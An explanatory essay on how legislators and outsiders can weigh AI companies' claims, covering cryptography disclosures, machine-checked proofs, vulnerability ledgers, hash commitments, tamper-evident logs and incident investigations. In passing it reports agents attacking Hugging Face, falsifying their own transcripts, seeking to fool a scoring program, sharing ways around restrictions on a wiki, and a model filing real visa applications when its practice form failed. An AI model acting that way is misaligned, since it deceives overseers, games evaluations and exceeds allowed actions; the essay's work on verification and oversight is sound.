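*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* raises a more basic problem with automated fact-checking. A tool's designers can't know that it has correctly labelled a claim as misinformation unless they know the tool is reliable, and they can't know that without knowing whether the claims it labels really are misinformation. The paper therefore recommends treating AI as one intermediary among many, with people free to challenge one another and the AI.

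Designers can avoid part of this circularity. They can test a checking tool by planting mistakes in summaries of a report and counting how many it finds. They can also build tools that trace a claim to its source and find the passages that support or weaken it. The reader, rather than the tool, can then judge whether a model is dangerous.

Singha Roy and colleagues' system does this with two AI agents. One searches the cited documents for evidence that supports a conclusion, and the other searches them for evidence that limits or contradicts it. The researchers gave this evidence to Luna and Sonnet 5 and had them revise their reports. GPT-5 then graded the reports against criteria that experts had written.

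| What the model had when it revised its report | Change in Luna's score | Change in Sonnet 5's score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | +0.4 | +1.1 |
| The full documents | +4.1 | +9.7 |
| The evidence that the two agents found | +4.4 | +12.0 |

The original reports had scored 68.3 and 64.4. Telling a model to improve its report without giving it new material barely raised the scores, while giving it selected evidence helped at least as much as giving it the full documents. The reports that gained most were also two to three times as long as the originals, so some of the gain may have come from covering more points.

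### A policy aide and a 300-page report

Suppose a policy aide has one afternoon to brief a minister on a 300-page report about a new AI model. Page 40 describes a test in which novices who used the model correctly planned twice as many laboratory procedures as novices who used only a search engine. According to page 212, the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, and nobody tried to carry out the procedures. The aide uploads the report to a chatbot, which writes, "The model doubles a novice's chance of making a biological weapon (page 40)."

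This sentence turns success at planning into success at making a weapon, and leaves out the missing safeguards. The aide could check it in several ways:

| Check | Would it reveal that the test covered only planning? | Would it reveal that the safeguards were off? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the chatbot if its summary is accurate | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Read page 40 | Yes | No |
| Ask a second chatbot for a summary | Perhaps | Perhaps, but it may omit the same caveat |
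| Ask a chatbot for every passage that limits the claim, with exact words and page numbers | Probably | Probably |
| Read page 40 and the section on how the testers worked | Yes | Yes |

Checking the citation is a good way to catch invented figures, but it can't reveal a caveat that appears 172 pages later. To find one, the aide has to start from the report and look for what the summary omits. She could search the file for words such as "safeguards", "limitation" and "did not", or have a chatbot list the passages that weaken each conclusion.

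If the chatbot gives exact quotations, she can search the report for them and quickly find any it invented, but she has no similar way to find passages it left out. So she should read the relevant sections herself for the few claims that might change the minister's decision.

She probably can't skip this step even if she gives the chatbot the whole report and careful instructions. Under those conditions, Luna materially overstated 12 percent of conclusions. At that rate, a summary with ten conclusions would have about a 72 percent chance of containing at least one material overstatement, if the errors were independent. If three of the ten conclusions matter to the minister, reading the pages behind them might take an hour.

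## How much weight do AI companies' own claims deserve?

The policy aide can check the chatbot's summary against the 300-page report, but she can't check the report itself if the company that built the model wrote it. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence about leading AI models either, because the developers hold the transcripts, test results and unreleased models. Those developers also gain or lose money depending on how people interpret the evidence. Even outside investigators may have to work on a company's terms, as the three researchers who examined the Hugging Face attack did.

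Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters in September 2026 that people can't fully rely on AI companies' word about how safe their models are. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), he complains that companies run models internally with safeguards switched off, so their published tests may not reflect how they use the models. OpenAI and Anthropic have admitted that safeguards were off during tests in which their models attacked other companies. These admissions support Chan's criticism, but they also show that companies sometimes publish embarrassing facts that outsiders would have struggled to discover.

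Goldman advised novices to look at an expert's interests. This is easiest when those interests all favor the same conclusion. A drug company wants people to think its drug is safe, so readers know which of its statements to discount. An AI company may want its model to look safe to regulators and powerful to investors, and many dangerous abilities are also valuable. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both pressures as the two companies prepared to sell shares to the public. OpenAI had just announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, and that only trusted testers would at first get its strongest abilities in that area. The announcement could suggest caution to a regulator and a technical lead to an investor.

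### Confession or advertisement?

People who find AI companies' warnings credible see them as admissions against the companies' own interests, like a car maker's announcement that its brakes are faulty. The car maker has to pay for a recall and gains no customers by admitting the fault. An AI company's warning can frighten customers and bring new restrictions, and the company could often have kept quiet.

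The restrictions can delay a company's work, and a company that merely wanted attention could find an easier way to get it. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report published by Geo News, cites anonymous sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI research on cryptography at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's code-breaking agency. One source said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. The NSA was also considering security clearances for such work and a right to see significant findings first.

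Sceptics can answer that a company that warns about what its AI can do is also advertising it. A company about to sell shares has a lot to gain from looking powerful. It may even welcome new rules if it can afford to comply with them and its smaller rivals can't.

Walsh (2026) makes a version of this charge in *Anthropic’s AI encryption scare was a PR stunt. It didn’t break anything*. In November 2026, rumours spread that AI had broken widely used encryption. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* lists vague social media posts by employees among the clues people were following. Anthropic then published four papers, one describing a new way for quantum computers to attack two encryption standards. Walsh complains that security staff had wasted a week on a theoretical result.

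The result was theoretical. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, on a kind of computer that nobody has built. For comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms. But Anthropic acknowledged that the attack was impractical, so Walsh's complaint applies better to the hints before the papers than to the papers. A formal announcement deserves more weight than an employee's teasing post, because the company can expect people to hold it to what it wrote.

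An AI company's warning about its own product can be true even if it also advertises the product. A legislator should judge the warning by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the company would issue it if it were true divided by the probability that the company would issue it if it were false. If those probabilities are 60 and 50 percent, the ratio is only 1.2. If the second is 5 percent, the ratio is 12. The legislator should therefore look for features that a false warning would probably lack.

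### The cryptography statement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They wrote that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, posed no immediate threat to the public, and did not affect the US government's "post-quantum" standards, which are newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

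A company's warning is more credible if the company spends money acting on it. Anthropic and OpenAI said they would finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. Suppose the hurry costs a company $50 million. A company that believes the weaknesses are real will pay that to avoid a larger loss, but one that has exaggerated them will pay only if the publicity is worth more. Publicity wouldn't be worth that much to most small software firms, but it might be to a company about to sell shares. Both companies would also have had to make the switch eventually, and outsiders can't check until 2027 whether they kept their word.

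The NSA's behaviour is better evidence. On 2 December it urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to the new standards. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) adds that the agency told them to find and remove several older encryption methods. The security expert Bruce Schneier was surprised, and his *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) points out that the replacement algorithms are all relatively new. The NSA would be unlikely to disrupt secret networks to help two companies with their publicity. But President Trump had already ordered a faster transition in June, so the discoveries may only have added to reasons the agency already had.

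True warnings are also more likely to contain details that could prove them wrong. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) named its two targets: HAWK, a scheme for signing digital documents, and a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Other cryptographers therefore knew exactly what to test. The December statement gave them almost nothing to test. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that neither the companies nor the government disclosed whether the flaws merely weaken the mathematical assumptions behind the affected methods or break them completely. The statement's phrase "weaknesses in some of the cryptography" could describe either.

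*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the guesses with which other people filled the gap. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main methods on the web today, were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a well-known cryptography library, suspected an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that would work on ordinary computers. Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him one such curve was "broken", a word cryptographers use more loosely than others do.

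The three sources pointing to elliptic curves could all be relying on the same disclosure, in which case their agreement adds little. Valsorda was inferring from the NSA's guidance, Prince from a briefing, and Schneier's source may have had a briefing too.

The companies have a good reason to keep an attack on working encryption secret, but this means the public gets the best evidence for the findings that matter least. Anthropic published its November papers with computer-checkable proofs and let a panel of outside cryptographers see the results beforehand. It published no proof of the December findings, which affect methods people actually use.

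Readers should also look for results that a company would rather not publish. Three of Anthropic's four November papers supported the security of the new kind of encryption, which is less newsworthy than an attack. Anthropic also disclosed that only AI models had compared the computer-checked statements with the claims in the papers. The December statement contains no comparable details, such as how many attempts failed or how much human experts helped. The companies wrote that they had reported the weaknesses "promptly", but outsiders can't judge that without the dates.

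The theory that companies issue warnings to attract regulation fits this case badly. In the same statement, Anthropic and OpenAI resisted restrictions that their own findings had encouraged, arguing that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more accommodating, saying in a podcast released the next day that the government was right to decide how such work is done and who sees the results.

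### Confirmation by someone with different interests

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doesn't sell AI models and gains nothing if investors think well of Anthropic. On 3 December its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse also saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

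How much the NCSC's statement adds depends on whether its experts checked the mathematics themselves. Suppose a legislator starts at even odds that the weaknesses are real, and the companies' word has a likelihood ratio of 1.2. If the British experts did check, they might call a real discovery valid 90 percent of the time and a false one 3 percent of the time, a ratio of 30. Together, the two statements would raise her odds to 36 to 1, or 97 percent. If the experts mostly took the Americans' word, they might still endorse a real discovery 90 percent of the time, but a false one 45 percent of the time. Their statement would then have a ratio of only 2, and her confidence should be 71 percent.

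Whitehouse said the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, and he didn't describe any check by the NCSC itself. He also used the news to persuade organisations that Britain's deadlines for switching were not optional. Still, an agency that depends on its technical reputation would take a serious risk by calling a discovery "valid" without good grounds. The NCSC left its deadline for the highest-priority systems at the end of 2030, which fits its view that the danger is not immediate.

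The US government's reassurance is less independent. In their joint statement, the NSA and two other agencies wrote that they had reached their assessment "in consultation with these technology companies". When the companies and the agencies both say there is no immediate threat, they may be repeating a single judgement.

Each part of the companies' statement has different support:

| What the companies claimed | Who else supports it | What could show that it is wrong |
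|---|---|---|
| The weaknesses are real | The NCSC and US agencies | Analysis by outside cryptographers, if they get the details |
| There is no immediate threat to the public | The NCSC, and US agencies that consulted the companies | A successful attack on systems in ordinary use |
| The new standards are unaffected | NIST, the US standards body, says it is confident in them, but apparently with the November papers in mind | An attack that works on both old and new methods |
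| The two companies made their discoveries separately | Nobody in public | Dated records from each company |
| They will move their own systems in the first half of 2027 | Nobody yet | Missed deadlines |

A legislator has good reason to believe the first claim and to support a faster move to the new standards. She has less reason to accept the companies' account of how they made the discoveries, because nobody else has vouched for it.

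### The espionage report of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and that the AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work. Many security researchers were sceptical. Anthropic had not named the victims or published "indicators of compromise", the technical traces, such as server addresses, that let defenders look for the same attackers in their own networks. Yann LeCun accused the company of scaring people so that governments would regulate freely available models out of existence.

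Anthropic admitted in the report that Claude had often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, for example by claiming to have stolen passwords that didn't work. A company that only wanted to advertise its model would probably have left that out. But Anthropic also argued that the abilities that made Claude useful to attackers made it crucial for defence, which is a sales pitch as well as a safety argument. Readers also had no way to check the 80 to 90 percent figure, which depends on how one counts the work.

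Anthropic withheld important evidence for both its 2025 espionage report and its 2026 cryptography discovery, but the cryptography claim deserves more confidence. A British agency publicly called the discovery valid, while sceptics of the espionage report had little to examine beyond Anthropic's own account. Secrecy was also easier to justify for the cryptography discovery, because publishing an attack on common encryption could help criminals everywhere, whereas security companies routinely publish indicators of compromise to help potential victims.

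The sceptics were right to ask for evidence, but its absence didn't show that the report was false. Later events made one part of the report more plausible. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during tests, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. These cases show that AI agents can carry out much of an attack, but not that a Chinese group used them that way in 2025, or how much of the work its members did themselves.

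### Trust in the right places

Government confirmation will reassure only people who trust governments. In surveys by the Pew Research Center in 2024, 59 percent of US adults had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 percent had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively. By contrast, 76 percent had at least a fair amount of confidence that scientists would act in the public's best interests. The questions differed, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

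In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 53 percent of people trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China. A finding that only American agencies have confirmed may therefore persuade few people elsewhere.

In the cryptography case, the public heard least from academics, the group Americans trust most. Soghoian writes that academic cryptographers have largely stayed silent and that, as he understands it, those who know the details are sworn to secrecy. Much of their field regards the NSA as a malicious actor, yet the NSA has been the most useful source of technical information. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them speak publicly, and to have NIST represent the government instead of the NSA.

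The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks societies should aim for well-placed trust, meaning that people trust those who are trustworthy and refuse to trust those who aren't. She has argued against aiming simply for more trust since her BBC Reith Lectures of 2002, *A Question of Trust*. People who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff, for example, would have been better off trusting less. On her view, such surveys don't by themselves show that AI companies and governments need to win more trust. She takes trustworthiness to consist of competence, honesty and reliability, and it can vary from task to task. One might trust a teacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus.

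A poll can't show whether trust is well placed. Suppose companies make 100 claims about their models, of which 60 are true. Outsiders with different interests confirm 48 of the true claims and mistakenly confirm 4 of the false ones. Someone who believes only the confirmed claims accepts 52 and makes 16 mistakes, believing 4 false claims and rejecting 12 true ones. Someone who picks 52 claims at random makes about 50 mistakes. A pollster would find these two people equally trusting. If the second person were persuaded to believe every claim, he would still make 40 mistakes, so he would do better to learn which claims outsiders had confirmed.

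O'Neill also argued that deception damages trust more than secrecy does. By that standard, Anthropic and OpenAI did fairly well on 5 December, because they told readers they were withholding their methods and dates. Employees who hint at a sensational discovery do worse, because they invite people to believe something they haven't claimed and won't have to defend.

Speakers can help others judge whether to trust them by making themselves vulnerable. O'Neill's example is a shop that lets customers return socks they don't like, which gives it a reason to sell good ones. Anthropic and OpenAI could do something similar by promising to publish the methods and the dates of discovery once most important systems have moved to the new standards. Cryptographers could then expose any exaggeration.

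## Which claims can be checked without trusting whoever makes them?

If Anthropic and OpenAI publish their cryptographic methods, any competent cryptographer can test them, even one who thinks both companies are lying. Few claims about AI are that easy to check. A distrustful outsider can check a formal mathematical proof on her own computer, and can confirm a reported flaw in a public program by running the program. She can check a log or a test score only if the company took certain steps beforehand. She cannot check other claims this way, no matter how much she spends.

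### Machine-checked proofs

In a formal proof, every step follows from the axioms of mathematics by fixed rules of logic, so a computer can check all of it. Most mathematicians who write formal proofs use a program called Lean. Writing them used to be very slow, and people spent about 20 work-years formalising a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines of code. Nobody has to read those lines or trust the AI that wrote them, because Lean checks each step.

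A person still has to read the statement of the theorem, because Lean confirms only that the code proves something, not that it proves what the paper claims. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean is wrong, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice that mistake, since nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, showed that someone can redefine the plus sign as multiplication and then get Lean to accept "1 + 0 = 0". Several of Lean's standard checks did not detect this.

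Some statements are very long. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest ones carefully. He thought the proof itself was the best evidence that the statement was right. This is reasonable, because a wrong definition would probably have made the list wrong and therefore impossible to prove.

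On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 mathematics problems. About 45 percent came with Lean code. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts that had no Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had broken an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

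This is weak evidence that the manuscripts with code are more reliable. The three withdrawals came from a single error, and 55 percent of the manuscripts had no code, so a random error would have had a 55 percent chance of starting in one of those. A better reason to trust the manuscripts with code is that a computer can check them, provided someone makes sure the code covers the main result. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript presents a proof of an algebra conjecture from 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. Lean has therefore not checked the main result, and OpenAI never said that it had.

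The outsider also has to run the code herself. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. Anthropic then gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where the code ran. Someone who suspected Anthropic of cheating would want to rent her own machine instead of using one Anthropic provided.

Lean itself can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it because of a bug in its kernel, the core program that checks the steps. The developers say they pushed a fix an hour after another user reported the bug (quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*). An independently written checker called nanoda did not have that bug, though Lean (2026)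 warns that a proof could exploit separate bugs in both programs at once. In another case, according to Lean's release notes, nanoda and the kernel accepted the same false proof. Using two checkers therefore adds less assurance than it would if their errors were fully independent.

An honest mathematician is very unlikely to hit a proof-checker bug that lets a false proof pass, but an AI system whose developers reward it for any proof that passes might find one by searching, as OpenAI's agents searched for ways to fool a scoring program. Running a surprising proof through several checkers is an easy precaution.

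A machine-checked proof settles whether a theorem is true, but not whether an AI found the proof without help or how often the AI failed. For example, readers have to trust OpenAI that its model made progress on about 9 percent of the problems it was given. That figure relies on the company's statement, reported in TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), that it gave the model about 4,000 problems.

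### Software flaws

A company that claims its model can find security flaws can report the flaws it finds to the people who maintain the software. A maintainer doesn't need to trust the company, because she can follow the steps in the report and see whether her program crashes. Checking a report takes longer than checking a proof in Lean, sometimes hours, but she knows the program well. If she publishes a fix, anyone can read the changed code.

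Anthropic has done this on a large scale since April 2026, when it started Project Glasswing to find flaws in important software. It publishes a dashboard of totals and a ledger with an entry for each flaw that it has reported or plans to report. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Number of findings | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 | Only Anthropic |
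| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 | Six firms that Anthropic engaged |
| The firms judged it real | 6,009 | The same firms |
| A maintainer received a report | 5,087 | The maintainers |
| A maintainer released a fix | 629 | Anyone who reads the code |

VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, reached a much harsher verdict from the same ledger in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted 37,966 findings and only 217 fixes, and said this looked like "a staggering failure". It also counted 419 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn and over 1,600 duplicates. The news site Infosecurity Magazine repeated the count of 217 in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

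Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's figures with Anthropic's dashboard and found that both sides had copied the numbers correctly. VulnCheck counted the ledger entries marked "fixed", while Anthropic's 629 includes every reported flaw that a maintainer has since patched. The choice of denominator matters even more. Dividing 217 by 37,966 gives 0.6 percent, but maintainers can't fix flaws nobody has reported to them. They had fixed about 12 percent of the flaws they knew about.

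VulnCheck had a better point about Anthropic's "true positive rate" of 94.2 percent, which covers only the 17 percent of findings that the outside firms reviewed and counts a flaw as real even if somebody had already reported it. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without the firms' review, in many cases because the maintainers had asked for them. Maintainers of curl, a data transfer program that runs on billions of devices, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports by November. They rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity, which is a true positive rate of 24 percent, far below Anthropic's figure.

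Maintainers also rate the flaws as less serious than Claude does. In an analysis that Cornelißen cites via VulnCheck, Claude rated 91.5 percent of the flaws as critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. It is easy to establish whether a program crashes, but the severity of a flaw depends on how people use the program and what an attacker could gain.

VulnCheck's research is good evidence for Anthropic's basic claim. It used public records to trace 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic, almost twice the 230 on Anthropic's dashboard. VulnCheck wanted to show that the project was mostly hype, so it had no reason to inflate that number. The public records are weaker evidence of who found a flaw first. In June, VulnCheck noticed several fixes that seemed to predate Anthropic's report to the maintainer. The maintainer might have found the flaw herself, or a rival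 might have reported it earlier.

### Publishing a hash first

Anthropic could show that it knew about a flaw by a certain date if it had published the details then, but attackers would have read them too. Publishing only a hash of the details avoids this problem. A hash function turns any document into a short string of characters, and changing a single comma in the document produces a completely different string. Anyone who has the document can compute its hash, but nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct a document from its hash or to find two documents with the same hash.

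For each flaw, Anthropic writes a document with the program's name, the flaw's location, the steps to reproduce it and Claude's severity rating. It publishes the document's hash in the ledger and keeps the document secret while the maintainer works on a fix. Once Anthropic publishes the document, readers can compute its hash and compare it with the one in the ledger. Even an extra space would change the hash, so Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) specifies the exact format, including the order of the fields. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortened the wait for readers by cutting the period of secrecy from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others.

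A match proves that the document existed, word for word, when the hash became public. The date printed beside the hash is not proof by itself, because Anthropic states that its "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than when it computed or listed the hash. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that the company did not update the ledger for about three months after launching it in May. An outsider who wants to know when Anthropic had a document should therefore look for the earliest copy of the ledger that lists its hash and was saved by someone else.

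Hashes also allow selective disclosure. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers. A fraud could publish a hash for each set, wait for the events, and reveal only the document that got all ten right. Readers can guard against this by counting the hashes. Anthropic never removes a hash from its ledger, so readers can see that it withdrew 419 entries, though they can't find out what an entry contained if Anthropic withdrew it before revealing the details.

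The hash of a very short document can give away its contents. If a company published the hash of the name of a broken encryption method, outsiders could hash the name of every method in use and see which one matched. Adding a long random number to the document before hashing it prevents this. A company could then use hashes for discoveries like those in the December cryptography statement, which are too dangerous to publish now. If the company released the document later, a match would show that it already had the method it described when it published the hash, and cryptographers could test whether that method worked.

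### Logs that reveal tampering

Investigators of an incident need to know that nobody edited the records after things went wrong. A developer can arrange this by including the previous entry's hash in each new one. If H is the hash function, the hash of entry number *n* is

*h*ₙ = H(entryₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Changing entry 500 changes its hash, and therefore the hash of every later entry. The company could still rewrite the whole log and recompute all the hashes, so it must regularly send the latest hash to outsiders, such as a regulator and a newspaper. If an investigator later recomputes the chain up to that point and gets the hash the outsiders received, nobody has altered, removed or inserted an entry in that part of the log since they received it. The company can also add a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce, so that it can't later disown the log.

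A related arrangement, a Merkle tree, combines the hashes in pairs and repeats this with the results until one hash is left. A company can then prove that a particular transcript is among a million in its log by supplying about 20 hashes, without revealing the others. Web browsers already use public logs of this kind to catch people who issue fraudulent website certificates.

These methods show that nobody changed a record afterwards, but not that it was true when the software wrote it. In the hospital example, the log would have preserved the agent's misleading note, "cleared redundant files". It would also have contained nothing about the second server, where no software was recording commands. During the attack on Hugging Face, some of OpenAI's agents put false entries into their own transcripts, and a hash chain would have preserved those too. To prevent false entries, a separate machine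 that the agent can't reach has to record the agent's commands as they happen.

### Signed photographs and videos

Camera makers and software companies use digital signatures to show where an image came from. The main standard is published by an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A camera that follows it computes a hash of each photograph, adds details such as the time, and signs the result with a secret key stored inside the camera. Editing software that follows the standard can add a signed list of changes. A viewer's software checks the signatures and whether the image still matches its hash.

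A valid signature shows that the file hasn't changed since someone with the signing key signed it. The scene may still be staged, or the camera may have filmed a screen showing a fake. If a robot maker signs a video of its robot, viewers know that the maker published it, but someone out of shot could have been operating the robot by remote control.

A missing signature is weak evidence that a video is fake, because most cameras don't add signatures and many websites remove them. Suppose 5 percent of genuine videos of AI incidents carry a valid signature and no fake ones do. Then all of the fake videos and 95 percent of the genuine ones are unsigned, so a missing signature multiplies the odds that a video is fake by only about 1.05.

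### Tests on private models

An outside tester may want to keep her questions secret so that developers can't train models on them, while a company wants to keep its model secret. One solution is for her to run the tests in a secure room on the company's premises and leave with only the scores. She learns how the model in the room performed, but the company could have put a better-behaved model there than the one it sells. Its staff might also be able to copy her questions.

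Special hardware can reduce how much a tester and an AI company need to trust each other. Some processors have a secure enclave, a protected area whose contents even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read. The tester and the company first agree on a program to run the test. The processor loads it and signs a statement containing the program's hash, so both can confirm that nobody has swapped the program. The company then sends in its encrypted model, the tester sends in her encrypted questions, and the program releases only the score.

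Both sides now have to trust the chip maker, and researchers have broken into several kinds of enclave. The tester also needs to confirm that the model in the enclave is the one customers use. If the program publishes a hash of the model, she can compare it with the hash of the version on sale, provided she can establish what the company is selling.

### Proofs of which model answered

A customer who sends a question to an AI company can't tell which model replied. The company, or a service that passes the question on, might have used a cheaper one. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a system called FlashProve that could rule this out. A tester could use the same kind of proof to verify a score:

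1. The company publishes a commitment to its model, which works like a hash and fixes the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves.
2. The tester sends her questions.
3. The company returns each answer with a cryptographic proof that the committed model produced it.
4. The tester checks the proofs on her own computer and marks the answers.

The proofs reveal nothing about the model's numbers, and the tester doesn't have to trust the company's staff or hardware. If customers receive proofs that refer to the same commitment, they know they are using the model she tested.

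The main obstacle is cost. FlashProve multiplies the cost of an answer by 70 to 95, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). A test that normally costs $10,000 to run could cost $700,000 or more.

Random checks could make this affordable. After receiving 10,000 answers, the tester could choose 100 at random and ask for proofs of only those. If the company had used another model for 5 percent of the answers, the chance that none of those appeared in the sample would be only 0.6 percent. The proofs would cost about as much as 7,000 to 9,500 ordinary answers, so the whole test would cost less than twice the normal amount. The company could still replace a handful of answers without being caught, but that would hardly change the score.

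Even with a proof for every answer, the test might be a poor one. The model may have recognised the test, or the company may have trained the model on similar questions. If the company ran the test itself, it might have tried 50 versions of the instructions and published a proof only for the best result. It could avoid that suspicion by publishing a hash of its full test plan, including the number of runs, before it started.

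### Forecasts, rare behaviour and motives

Publishing a forecast stops the forecaster from changing it later, but outsiders must still wait for the outcome, and a single outcome may tell them little. Suppose one expert says there is a 10 percent chance that AI will cause a certain disaster next year, and another says 1 percent. If the disaster happens, that is strong evidence for the first expert, with a likelihood ratio of 10. If it doesn't, the ratio is only 1.1 in favour of the second. Even after 20 independent forecasts like this with no disaster, the ratio would be less than 7.

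Rare behaviour is hard to rule out because it takes so many trials. By the same arithmetic as for spot checks, a company needs about three million sessions without a case to show that its model does something dangerous less than once in a million sessions. If the model misbehaves only when it sees a secret phrase, even a billion ordinary sessions may not reveal it. Cryptography can prove that the company ran the sessions honestly, but the sessions may still not be representative.

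Motives are even harder to check, because no record contains them directly. OpenAI and the outside investigators disagreed about whether the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly looking for solutions to their tasks or for a way to fool the scoring program. The two sides might have interpreted even a perfect, tamper-evident log differently.

Researchers could learn more by putting the same model back in the same situation, giving it the solutions, and seeing whether it still went after the scoring program. A cryptographic proof could assure outsiders that it was the same model. But someone would first have to persuade or compel OpenAI to make that model available.

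## Who should investigate AI incidents, and with what powers?

Several US authorities could try to make OpenAI hand over records of the attack on Hugging Face. A group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve evidence. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Senator Josh Hawley sent it 16 questions to answer by 1 October 2026. But these authorities may be poorly suited to working out what happened, because prosecutors look for broken laws and senators employ few engineers. The outsiders who read the agents' transcripts needed OpenAI's permission and worked on its terms.

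An investigation's credibility depends heavily on who chooses the questions, who holds the data and who controls publication:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the questions | Who holds the data | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company reports on itself | The company | The company | The company |
| Company invites outsiders | Both, by negotiation | The company, which decides what to show | The outsiders, but the company can usually redact |
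| Company reports to a regulator | Lawmakers and the regulator | The company, which must hand over what the law requires | The regulator, which may have to keep reports secret |
| Investigation board with subpoena power | The board | The company, but the board can demand it | The board, within limits set by law |

### What companies disclose on their own

A company usually learns of an incident first and knows its own systems best. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form failed to load, so the model found the real one online. The department processed none of the applications, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Without that report,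 officials might never have connected the applications with an AI company.

OpenAI was less forthcoming about an incident in May, when its agents used DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, to share ways of getting round the company's restrictions. TNW's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* reports that in late August two outside researchers discovered more than 15,000 edits by searching the web. According to Reuters, OpenAI officials had known for weeks without telling the public. The researchers had only circumstantial evidence of who ran the agents, such as account names and traffic from Microsoft's cloud service, while OpenAI had far better evidence in its own records.

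Companies can also overlook incidents. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic used AI to search about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests, and in July it disclosed three attacks on other organisations. The search had missed a set of transcripts. Preparing for an outside review by METR exposed the gap in August, when staff collecting material came across these transcripts and found a fourth attack, from January.

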